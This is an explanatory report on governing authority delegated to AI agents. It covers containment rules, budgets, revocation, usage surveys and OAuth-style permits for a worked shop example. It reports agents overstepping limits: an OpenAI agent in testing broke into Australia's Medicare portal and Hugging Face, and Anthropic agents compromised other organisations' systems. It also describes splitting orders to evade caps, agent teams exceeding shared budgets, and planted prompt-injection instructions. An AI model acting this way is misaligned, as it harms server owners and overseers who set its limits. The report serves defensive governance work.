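# Bounded delegation to AI agents: can governance tools be ready before the systems are in use?

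## What is bounded delegation, and which tools does it need?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change things outside it, with limited human input. For example, a system that plans a week of meals, orders the ingredients and pays for them is an agent, but a chatbot that suggests a recipe is not. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They declined to choose a definition and instead looked for four properties: autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality (the ability to handle loosely worded instructions). In practice, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer.

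An AI agent that spends money or changes records acts on the authority of a principal, the person or organisation it represents. Delegated authority is the part of the principal's own power to act that the principal hands over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into pieces because delegation also transfers responsibility, so somebody has to answer for the outcome. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) separates full delegation, where the agent acts without constraints, from scoped delegation, where it may use only some of the delegator's powers, and conditional delegation, where it may act only in stated circumstances. Bounded delegation combines scope with conditions. The principal grants authority within explicit limits on actions, resources, duration and onward delegation, and keeps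 the power to check and withdraw it.

### A shop and its ordering agent

Suppose a shop lets an agent reorder its stock. The agent may spend up to £500 an order and £5,000 a month, may buy only from approved suppliers, and holds this authority for 30 days. It may pass a smaller limit to a second AI agent, called a sub-agent, that handles packaging.

The shop should first ask whether it needs an agent. If the task is only to reorder paper cups whenever the stock falls below 20 boxes, a fixed rule will do. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that teams record why an agent is warranted before they build one. In their worked examples, a hospital discharge system meets all six of their criteria, while a code-review assistant fails four and is replaced by a simpler program. We assume that the shop's agent meets the criteria, because it has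 to read suppliers' emails, compare offers and judge quantities.

The shop then sorts the agent's possible actions into Arora and colleagues' three tiers: actions the agent may take alone, actions it may only propose, and actions it may never take. The agent may place a £300 order alone, but it must propose an £800 order for the owner's approval, and it may never add a supplier to the approved list. Arora and colleagues also want explicit stop conditions, such as a limit on how many times the agent can attempt a failed order, because they consider their absence a common source of runaway behaviour.

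Josiah Dykstra, a security researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, argues in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) that accountable humans must decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review first and which nobody may delegate. The agent works within that policy and does not write it. Dykstra adds that authority should shrink as the evidence behind an action gets thinner, and that any chain of delegation must lead back to a human in a form the human can interpret. A shop that tells its agent to "use judgement on big orders" has not bounded the delegation, because it has left those decisions to the agent.

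Even the shop's simple limits can fail. An agent can split a £900 purchase into two £450 orders. A 30-day grant that starts in mid-March runs into April, so if "month" means calendar month, the agent may spend £10,000 under that grant. If the owner gets tired of reviewing £600 orders and starts approving them without checking, the effective limit has risen without anyone deciding to raise it. This gradual widening is called authority creep.

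To make the limits hold, the shop needs governance tools, which are technical, legal or organisational means of setting, enforcing, recording or withdrawing delegated authority. It needs eight: identity, scoped permission, attenuation, revocation, records, independent checking, incident reporting and assigned liability.

Identity matters first to the supplier, which has to establish whose software sent the order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable chain of authority from the person to the agent, so a third party can confirm when and under what conditions the agent may act. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) divides the underlying record into ownership, which ties the agent to the human responsible for it, and delegation, which gives the agent a right to act between two dates.

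Scoped permission is the shop's list of limits in a form that a machine can test. The test has to run outside the agent. An instruction such as "never spend more than £500" may influence the agent's behaviour, but only a separate check at the point of payment can block a £501 order.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as one agent passes it to the next. Write P(x) for the set of actions that x may take. A delegation from x to y satisfies the containment condition when

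P(y) ⊆ P(x)

which means that every action open to the delegate is also open to the delegator. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imposes a version of this condition on every link in a chain. Where several parties set hard limits, he keeps only the actions that all of them permit. If the shop's bank caps card payments at £300, the ordering agent's real ceiling is £300, whatever the shop wrote.

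To apply the condition, somebody has to compare the two grants limit by limit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) breaks the comparison into permissions, scope, remaining budget and end date. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds depth, the number of further times a delegate may hand authority on. Here are two grants that the ordering agent might try to make to the packaging agent at the start of the month:

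| Limit | Ordering agent holds | Grant that satisfies containment | Grant that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | £500 | £200 | £200 |
| Per month | £5,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Suppliers | 12 approved firms | 2 of the 12 | The same 2, plus one firm off the list |
| Duration | 30 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Onward delegation | One level | None | None |

The grant in the last column allows far less money and time than the ordering agent's own authority. It still fails because it would allow an order to the unlisted firm, which the ordering agent could not place itself. *DelegateGuard* describes a similar case. An agent may send a contract summary to its user and to internal systems, and the software rejects its attempt to add an outside web address to a helper's allowed destinations.

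Software can also grant only those requested rights that the delegating agent already holds, and log the ones it removes. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a public grievance system in which an attachment contains a planted instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. A department agent passes the request to an action agent. The department agent never had the right to pay refunds, so the software removes that right at the handoff without a filter having to recognise the attack. The log records that the instruction came from retrieved content.

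The rule works for chains of any length, because if C lies within B and B within A, then C lies within A. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves from this that delegation cannot amplify authority, provided that every handoff narrows the grant and an enforcement point checks every call. Darapaneni and colleagues use assumed numbers to illustrate the value of both conditions. If 8 per cent of handoffs request more authority than the delegator has and there are no checks, 48.7 per cent of tasks that pass through eight handoffs end in an action outside the original authority. A check at each handoff that catches 95 per cent of the excess requests cuts this to 3.16 per cent, and a further check on the action itself that catches 90 per cent of the rest cuts it to 0.32 per cent. The model treats errors at different handoffs as independent, which would not hold if an attacker controlled the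 input.

In the same model, however, 34 per cent of tasks drift from their original goal over eight handoffs, and authority checks do not prevent this. For example, the shop's agent could keep buying umbrellas through a dry June, in £490 orders from an approved supplier, and every order would satisfy containment.

The monthly limit raises a separate difficulty because it applies to orders taken together. Suppose the ordering agent has spent £1,400 and has £3,600 left. It gives £2,000 each to the packaging agent and another agent that buys drinks. Each grant is below £3,600, but together they total £4,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of concurrent sub-agents sum to no more than the parent's remainder, and that the accounting be atomic, meaning the system checks and deducts in one indivisible step. A permit cannot do this by itself. In *AIP* (2026),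 a protocol for delegation credentials, each permit carries a spending ceiling, but the surrounding software has to keep the running total.

Some experimental evidence suggests that telling the agents about the total is not enough. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave a team of three AI agents a shared limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four of five when the live count was displayed. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st run, the team never exceeded the limit. Five trials per arrangement is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect when each agent has good reasons for its own runs and none is responsible for the total.

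Communication failures can also cause an agent to exceed its total budget. For example, the agent sends a £450 order, the supplier's site does not respond, and the software credits the £450 back and orders elsewhere. If the first order then goes through, the agent has paid for both. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats spending authority as something an agent uses up. The system cannot restore it just because time has passed, and must first find out what happened to the order. The paper cites an earlier count of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

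*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds early proposals converging on four ideas: preserve the chain, narrow authority at each hop, tie authority to a task, and keep audit evidence. But it describes this as a design intuition shared by a few sources. The containment condition is much older than AI agents and is not seriously disputed. *Mandato* (2026), a scheme for signed mandates, points to its counterpart in the civil law of sub-delegation. The scheme also applies the condition to oversight, so if the shop requires human confirmation for an action, a sub-agent's mandate cannot make that action automatic.

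### After the agent has started work

Expiry ends the agent's authority on day 30. If the agent starts placing nonsensical orders on day 9, the owner needs revocation, which withdraws authority already granted so that neither the agent nor its sub-agents can use it. A revocation may take time to reach a sub-agent that is offline, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* calls for a stated maximum delay, with short-lived grants and a live check for high-risk actions. Ferreira separates revoking an agent's mandate from shutting the agent down, since different parties may hold the two powers. The shop can end the agent's right to buy, but perhaps only the vendor that runs the program can shut it down, and neither step recalls goods that have already left the warehouse.

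Records let the owner work out what went wrong. In Darapaneni and colleagues' scheme, the record of each handoff shows what the delegator requested, what the system granted, what it cut and where the instruction came from. Dykstra warns against relying on records that the agent controls. If an agent writes a software patch, writes the tests for it and certifies the results, nobody else has checked its work. The shop can compare the agent's log with the bank statement and the delivery notes, which the agent did not write. A second AI model with the same prompts and data would be a poor substitute for these outside records because it is likely to share the first one's mistakes. When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, Tomašev and colleagues have it verify the sub-agent's work and pass signed confirmations up the chain. The party at the top can then check both the work and whether it was verified.

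Incident reporting is the tool a single shop has the least reason to build, because almost all the benefit goes to the vendor and other shops. A vendor may sell the same ordering agent to thousands of shops. If one owner discovers that a line in a supplier's email makes the agent double its orders, the vendor and the other owners need to know.

Assigned liability determines who bears the loss when the packaging agent buys £1,000 of the wrong boxes. In the scheme described by Tomašev and colleagues, liability follows the chain of contracts, and each delegator holds its own delegate to account. Software owns nothing and can't owe a duty, so this works only if a person or company is legally responsible at every link. Darapaneni and colleagues regard it as an open question how liability law might divide the loss among the shop, the vendor and the maker of the underlying model.

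### What people bring to delegation that software does not

Shops have always delegated buying to employees, mostly without signed permits or subset tests. Dykstra asks why delegation to software should strain security in a way that delegation to people did not. He answers that people work within an accountability system that software agents lack, and he identifies four differences.

Human delegates are responsible for their decisions by default. A stock manager who approves a bad order can face questions, discipline or a lawsuit. If an AI agent approves the order, nobody is responsible unless someone has designed the surrounding system to assign responsibility.

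Agents can also work too fast for existing review processes, because sign-offs and audits developed around the amount of work that people produce. An owner can read the ten orders a manager places in a week, but an agent and its sub-agents might place a hundred small ones overnight. A review process built for ten will either delay the orders or approve them without proper checks.

Outsiders can also misdirect an agent more easily than a human buyer. They may only need to place text in a document that the agent reads, whereas they would have to deceive or bribe a human buyer, which firms train staff to expect.

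Finally, people signal the limits of their understanding by hedging, saying that they don't know, or taking the problem to someone senior, and colleagues learn to read these signs. Dykstra argues that current AI systems produce equally fluent text whether or not there is a sound basis for it.

Human delegation often fails too, and Tomašev and colleagues catalogue several of the ways. Employees pursue their own interests at the principal's expense (economists call this the principal-agent problem), juniors hesitate to challenge seniors, and people carry out instructions within a "zone of indifference" without examining them. Dykstra concedes this and claims only that human delegation comes "wrapped in accountability mechanisms that took institutions centuries to build". Failures still happen, but these mechanisms give the principal some way to notice them and someone to hold to account.

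That reply seems right, although the four differences are not equally strong. Steering looks like a matter of degree, since clerks pay fake invoices too. The point about uncertainty describes current systems, and better training might change it. The difference in pace is harder to dismiss, because speed is much of the reason for using an agent. The responsibility gap is real but smaller than it seems. Darapaneni and colleagues think a court would probably treat an agent as the deploying organisation's instrument and bind that organisation, so the hard part is deciding how to divide blame along the chain.

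Software also has the advantage that it can enforce some limits before they are broken. A payment check can refuse every order above £500, whereas an employee with a company card can overspend and explain later. Delegation to an agent can therefore be tighter than delegation to a person when a machine can test the limit, but is likely to be looser when the limit depends on judgement. Dykstra gives arguments and worked examples but no measurements, so the size of the accountability gap in practice remains unknown.

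### Who can supply the tools, and what "ready" means

The deploying firm can act soonest. The shop and its vendor can set spending limits and keep records today, but they can also choose not to. Standards organisations write common formats so that a supplier's software can read the shop's permit, but adoption is usually voluntary. Payment networks are unusually powerful for their size because they can refuse a transaction as it happens and use their contracts to decide who bears a loss. Legislatures create duties and allocate liability. Within the powers legislatures give them, regulators turn those duties into detailed rules, inspect firms and impose penalties. Courts decide who pays in a particular dispute, normally after the harm has occurred.

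Government security agencies mostly give advice. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released guidance on adopting agentic AI, written jointly with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance covers five kinds of risk, according to the trade publication TechInformed: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. A shop could learn from this guidance but would need another tool to stop an order.

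This is why it helps to separate three stages. A tool is published when its text is out, usable when an ordinary deployer can adopt a working version, and required when a law, a contract or a supervisor enforces it. The joint guidance is published. Attenuation has gone further, since *Access Control for Agentic AI* describes a working implementation, tested on 5,400 generated delegation chains, that verifies each handoff in about 0.22 milliseconds. Yet according to Darapaneni and colleagues, the two main protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other do not carry the delegator's authority across a handoff, so the deployer has to build that part around them. A bank with a security team may manage this, but the shop would have to wait for a vendor.

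Whether a tool arrived "before production" depends on whether arrival means publication, a working product or a requirement to use it. A system is in production when people use it for real tasks with real consequences, rather than in a test or pilot. Suppose the shop's agent places its first real order on 1 March. A standards body published a format for spending permits the previous 1 October, the vendor ships a working version on 1 June, and the payment network requires it from the following 1 January. The format was then published five months before production. The governance lag, the time between a system's use in production and the point at which a tool for governing it is usable or required, is three months if we count to the working version and ten if we count to the requirement.

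The stages can also come in the wrong order. A legislature might require firms to be able to revoke a sub-agent's authority within a minute before any vendor sells a product that can do it. Firms would then have to give up sub-agents, break the rule, or certify a control that does not work. The date that matters to a careful shop is when the tool becomes usable. The shop's suppliers and customers have no say in what it installs, so unless it adopts the tool voluntarily, they get no protection until somebody requires the tool.

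## How many AI agents are already at work, and with how much authority?

A governance lag starts when a system goes into production, so we need to know which agents are in production, but nobody has a complete count. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) notes that developers, researchers and governments all lack a clear picture of what people use agents for. The available evidence comes from product documents, software downloads, surveys of firms and one developer's usage logs. These sources measure different things, so the headline figures differ widely.

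### The products on sale at the end of 2025

The AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, catalogues 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues chose them from 95 candidates and filled in 45 fields for each, including price, underlying model, approval requirements and emergency stops. They used public information and did not test how the agents behave. They gave the developers four weeks to send corrections, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

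Developers released 24 of these 30 products, or gave them major agentic features, in 2024 or 2025. Thirteen of the 30 are platforms that businesses use to build agents for office work, twelve are chat applications with tools attached, and five operate a web browser, a phone or a computer.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries. The share was highest for business platforms, at 66 per cent. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, which is a developer's report on a product's risks and tests. Other developers published, at most, tests of the underlying model. Such tests are a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools, memory and permissions the developer adds to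 the model.

An empty field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because a vendor may show its test results to customers under contract. But people outside the contract, such as a supplier who receives an agent's order, can't see those results. Only 7 of the 30 agents had published, stable details that a website could use to recognise them.

The index also grades autonomy on a scale from 1, where the user directs every step, to 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants are mostly between 1 and 3, and browser agents are at 4 or 5. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before it completes a purchase, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser works by itself once the user gives it a task. Business platforms are harder to grade because a person sets up the agent step by step, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a changed database record can trigger it with nobody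 present. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but its customers can let automatically triggered agents work in the background without it.

Stopping an agent is not always simple either. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously had none. On some business platforms, customers can't stop one agent without stopping them all. If our shop used such a platform, withdrawing the packaging agent's authority could mean shutting down the ordering agent too.

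### From reading to acting

Stein studied the tools that agents call on, which gives a better indication of how much people use agents than a list of products does. Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a small program called a server offers tools to the agent. A tool might read a calendar or send a payment. Stein collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. He separated those that read or analyse data from those that change something outside the agent, which he calls action tools.

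Action tools' share of all use rose from 27 to 65 per cent over those 16 months. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, accounted for most of the increase. These are the hardest to bound, because permission to click a mouse lets an agent do nearly everything a person could do at the same screen.

"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could track for 3,854 servers. After downloading a server, a developer may never run it or may call it a million times. The figures also exclude tools that firms build privately. They are therefore better evidence of a trend than of the amount of work agents do.

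Software development accounts for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads. Most action tools support work of medium consequence, such as editing files. Stein judged consequence by matching each tool to an occupation and looking up how much that occupation's decisions matter. Financial transactions are a growing exception, and some public tools already place trades or send cryptocurrency.

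Public tools can also give some warning of what AI companies will add to their own products. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. A regulator watching the public repositories would have had four to eight months' notice. Stein has tried out this kind of monitoring with the UK's financial authorities.

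Consumers now also have agents that can spend money. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*. Meta sells a rival called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA (October 2026), in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

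Zuckerberg's figure covers accounts, not purchases, and setting up an account is a much smaller step than letting an agent shop. Still, if only one in a hundred account holders had let Muse buy something, that would be 100,000 people.

### Why the surveys disagree

Firms answered questions about their AI agents in three surveys from 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations (IDM, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*). *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a survey by Genpact, which sells technology services to businesses. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) presents survey results from the trade publication VentureBeat.

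| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling AI agents | 40% (27% a year earlier) |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Smaller organisations | Scaling AI agents | 22% (no change) |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | All | Scaling agents in IT | 12% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | All | Scaling agents in manufacturing | 3% |
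| Genpact, 2026 | All | Agents in production | 79% |
| Genpact, 2026 | All | Agents in broad and consistent use across functions | 20% |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | Organisations that deploy autonomous agents | Allow some production changes without human review, or are preparing to within a year | 56% (75% in July) |

Much of the spread comes from differences in wording. Genpact's 79 and 20 per cent come from the same survey, so for many of those firms "in production" probably means an agent or two in one department. McKinsey's "scaling" suggests that a firm has got past its first trials and is extending the agent's use. McKinsey's 2025 survey, which Staufer and colleagues cite, gives a higher figure, 62 per cent, for the looser category of respondents who were at least experimenting with agents.

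About 36 per cent of McKinsey's 2026 respondents work for the larger organisations. Combining the two size groups in that proportion suggests that roughly 28 per cent of all respondents' organisations were scaling agents somewhere. In any single business function, the share was no higher than 12 per cent, so firms that use agents seem to use them in a few places rather than throughout.

About two in ten of McKinsey's survey respondents are scaling coding agents, but only 10 per cent are scaling agents in software engineering, which looks like the same activity. The full report, *The state of AI in 2026*, lists coding agents separately from systems that act autonomously across workflows, and respondents may have made the same distinction.

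VentureBeat's question is the most useful here because it covers what agents are allowed to do, not only whether a firm has them. The 56 per cent includes both firms that already let automated tests decide whether a "production change" (new code or a system change that goes live) is safe and firms that plan to. The fall from 75 per cent in a single month is hard to interpret, because it could reflect greater caution among firms or a different mix of respondents.

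I give the most weight to McKinsey's figures on how far agents have spread, and very little to Genpact's 79 per cent, because so few of Genpact's respondents reported broad use.

### How often a person approves the action

Usage logs are better evidence than surveys for how much authority people give agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or sending a message) from customers who build on its Claude models. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

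Those percentages are fairly reassuring, but they still leave about 270,000 calls in the sample with no apparent human involvement and about 8,000 that nobody could undo. The share per action also understates the share per job. Suppose each action has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible. A job of 100 actions then has a

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

chance of including at least one. In practice irreversible actions must cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real figure would be lower for an agent that edits code and higher for one that writes to customers.

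These numbers may be imprecise. Claude itself classified the calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Anthropic could not tell whether a given financial trade was real or simulated, and it might have missed a human who reviewed the work later. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before the launch of Dots.

People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so the tasks that are hardest to check afterwards also tend to be checked least while they are under way.

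People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening.

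This is plausible, but interruption is a weaker safeguard than approval because it comes after the agent has started, which is too late if the first step is irreversible. Many interruptions also have little to do with overseeing risk; 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also gets harder as the work gets longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile of length went from under 25 minutes to over 45.

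### How a pilot gains powers

A Claude Code user chooses to turn on automatic approval, but an agent's authority in an organisation can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes this authority creep in financial firms. A firm first deploys an agent as decision support, with a person confirming its recommendations. Staff then gradually relax the confirmations and raise the thresholds. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system while the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot.

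At a hypothetical bank, an agent recommends refunds, and in January an employee approves each one. By March the agent has made 500 good recommendations, so a manager lets it pay refunds below £50 without approval. The limit goes up to £250 in June and £1,000 in September. Each increase looks like a change to a setting, so nobody sends the system back to the risk committee, whose file still describes a tool that can't pay anyone. The case for each increase is also weaker than it seems, because a good record on £50 refunds is poor evidence about £1,000 refunds, which are more attractive to fraudsters.

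When a customer disputes one of those payments, the bank may struggle to say who allowed it. Joshi and colleagues describe firms where the product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy, so no team can reconstruct who authorised the action.

Joshi and colleagues call authority creep and diffuse accountability the dominant failures in practice. They cite only one source and give no case data, so we don't know how common the pattern is. The mechanism still seems likely to me, because it requires only busy people and a system that mostly works, and the Claude Code figures show individuals loosening controls in a similar way.

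Authority creep also makes it hard to say when the governance lag began. The bank's agent went into production in March, when it first paid a customer without asking for approval. If the bank still calls it a pilot in September, a survey of agents in production will leave it out, and any rule that applies only from full deployment won't cover it.

### The Medicare portal breach

An agent can also do damage before its release. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company was running the agent "during internal training and evaluation", without the usual safeguards of its public models.

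Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Together with later reporting, they give this sequence in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Days after breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
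| 12 August | 54 | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 23 September | 96 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 29 September | 102 | OpenAI apologises |
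| 10 November | 144 | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

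OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but it took almost two months to find the breach. It started looking only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company says it held back its findings from mid-August because it wanted to give the government a full account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

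The warning then went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. It reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government had no fast route for such a report.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends, among other things, that the Australian government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government, which commissioned the review, accepted all 18 recommendations and plans legislation for 2027. The new regulator's standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

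Companies have disclosed other incidents besides the Medicare breach. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Smalley and Greig report that Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. We can't work out how often agents misbehave from these disclosures, because they include only the cases the companies found and chose to publish.

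The breach shows that having tools ready "before production" can be too late. OpenAI's agent was still in testing when it broke into a real server. The usual distinction between testing and production works only if the test is sealed off from the outside world, and this one had live internet access. OpenAI has since blocked that access in its research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead. Agents that can find and exploit security holes need enforced limits and monitoring before testing begins.

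### Which uses are already past the point

Coding agents are clearly in production. They account for most of the tool downloads, almost half of the calls in Anthropic's sample and a good share of what large firms are scaling. Any tool for governing them that becomes usable now is late. Office agents that update customer records or handle IT requests are also already in use at many large firms, though at fewer small ones. Personal agents that send email and buy things have been on the market since September 2026, so rules for them are also late, though so far only by a few months.

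AI agents can make larger payments and financial trades with existing tools, and use of these tools is growing, but there is no good public count of how much money agents move without approval. It is safest to assume that some firms already let agents make these transactions without approval.

Governance tools could still be ready before other uses become common. Manufacturing has barely begun to use agents, at 3 per cent in McKinsey's survey. Anthropic found few actions that combined high risk with high autonomy, although it expects more of them. Delegation between agents from different companies also looked immature at the end of 2025, when only 6 of the 30 indexed agents supported Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents communicate with one another. That figure is a year old and may have risen a lot. But if this kind of delegation is still rare, standards for passing limited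 authority from one company's agent to another's could arrive before most firms depend on it.

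## Which technical tools for limiting an agent's authority exist today?

Most of the tools our shop needs already exist, and several are older than AI agents. Engineers developed the older ones so that one program could use another on a person's behalf without knowing that person's password. The remaining work is mostly connecting the tools so that a limit the shop sets still holds when an order reaches a sub-agent, a supplier and a bank that all run different software.

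### One order, step by step

Suppose the ordering agent is about to buy £280 of paper cups from an approved supplier. It first needs its own identity. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that skips this step. A team in a hurry connects a purchasing agent to the company's systems through an existing service account, a login for programs that already has broad purchasing powers. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has bought items outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The account's permissions allowed all of this, and no named person is answerable for the agent.

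SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program its own credentials. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes the procedure for an AI agent. First, a person registers the agent with its purpose, owner, permitted tools and level of risk. The program then presents evidence about its code and the machine it is running on. A separate service checks the evidence and issues an identity document that soon expires, so nobody has to store a permanent secret inside the program.

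An agent's identity can still be too vague to be useful. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that engineers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. A thousand shops may use the same ordering agent. If all a supplier knows is the software's name, the supplier can't tell our shop's copy from one that another shop shut down yesterday.

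The agent next needs permission. Under OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012, the owner logs in to an authorisation server and approves the agent's access. The server then issues a token (a digital permit), which the agent presents with each request instead of the owner's password. The token can expire within minutes, and the server can refuse to issue another. Anyone who has let an app read their online calendar has probably used OAuth.

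Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels called scopes, such as "orders.write". That scope would allow a £5 order and a £50,000 order alike. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension published in 2023, let the agent ask for something more exact:

```
{
  "type": "stock_order",
  "actions": ["place_order"],
  "supplier": "Brightcup Ltd",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "GBP", "amount": "280.00" }
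}
```

The authorisation server compares this request with the owner's limits and the month's running total before it issues the token. It would send an £800 request to the owner. We made up the field names in this example because the extension standardises how to send such details but leaves their meaning to the parties. The extension includes no common vocabulary for shop orders, so the supplier's software has to be programmed to interpret "stock_order".

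Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. A further extension called DPoP requires the agent to prove, with each request, that it also holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

When the ordering agent hands work to the packaging agent, it should not hand over its own token. It can exchange that token at the authorisation server for a narrower one, such as one that allows orders of up to £200 each from two suppliers for the next ten minutes. The server can apply the containment condition by refusing any request that exceeds the ordering agent's authority.

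A single order may also pass through several programs inside the vendor's systems. Transaction Tokens, a draft standard, attach a short-lived signed record to the order when it enters those systems. The record shows who started the order and for what purpose, and later programs can't widen that purpose. But the tokens work only within one organisation's systems, so they don't solve the problem of reaching the supplier.

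The supplier's software checks the token's signature and expiry, confirms that the token is meant for this supplier, and compares the amount with the order. It should reject a £290 order on a £280 token. However, the supplier has little reason to enforce a limit that protects the shop's money, and could ship the goods anyway to make the sale. The shop therefore needs a second check at the point of payment.

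Google published the Agent Payments Protocol for purchases made by AI agents in September 2025, with backing from more than 60 other organisations. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a customer has authorised. If the customer is present, she approves the final basket and signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. If she is away, the agent relies on an intent mandate she signed earlier, which sets conditions such as a price ceiling and an end date. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present. The bank can then refuse the payment, and in a later dispute all parties have the same evidence of what the customer signed.

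That evidence could also work against the shop. If the owner signs a mandate for "packaging up to £500" and the agent buys £500 of the wrong boxes, the supplier can cite the signature. The shop's agent and its supplier may also support different schemes for agent payments, since Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe each launched their own in 2025.

The authorisation server, the supplier and the bank each log the order, and a shared order number lets the owner match the three logs.

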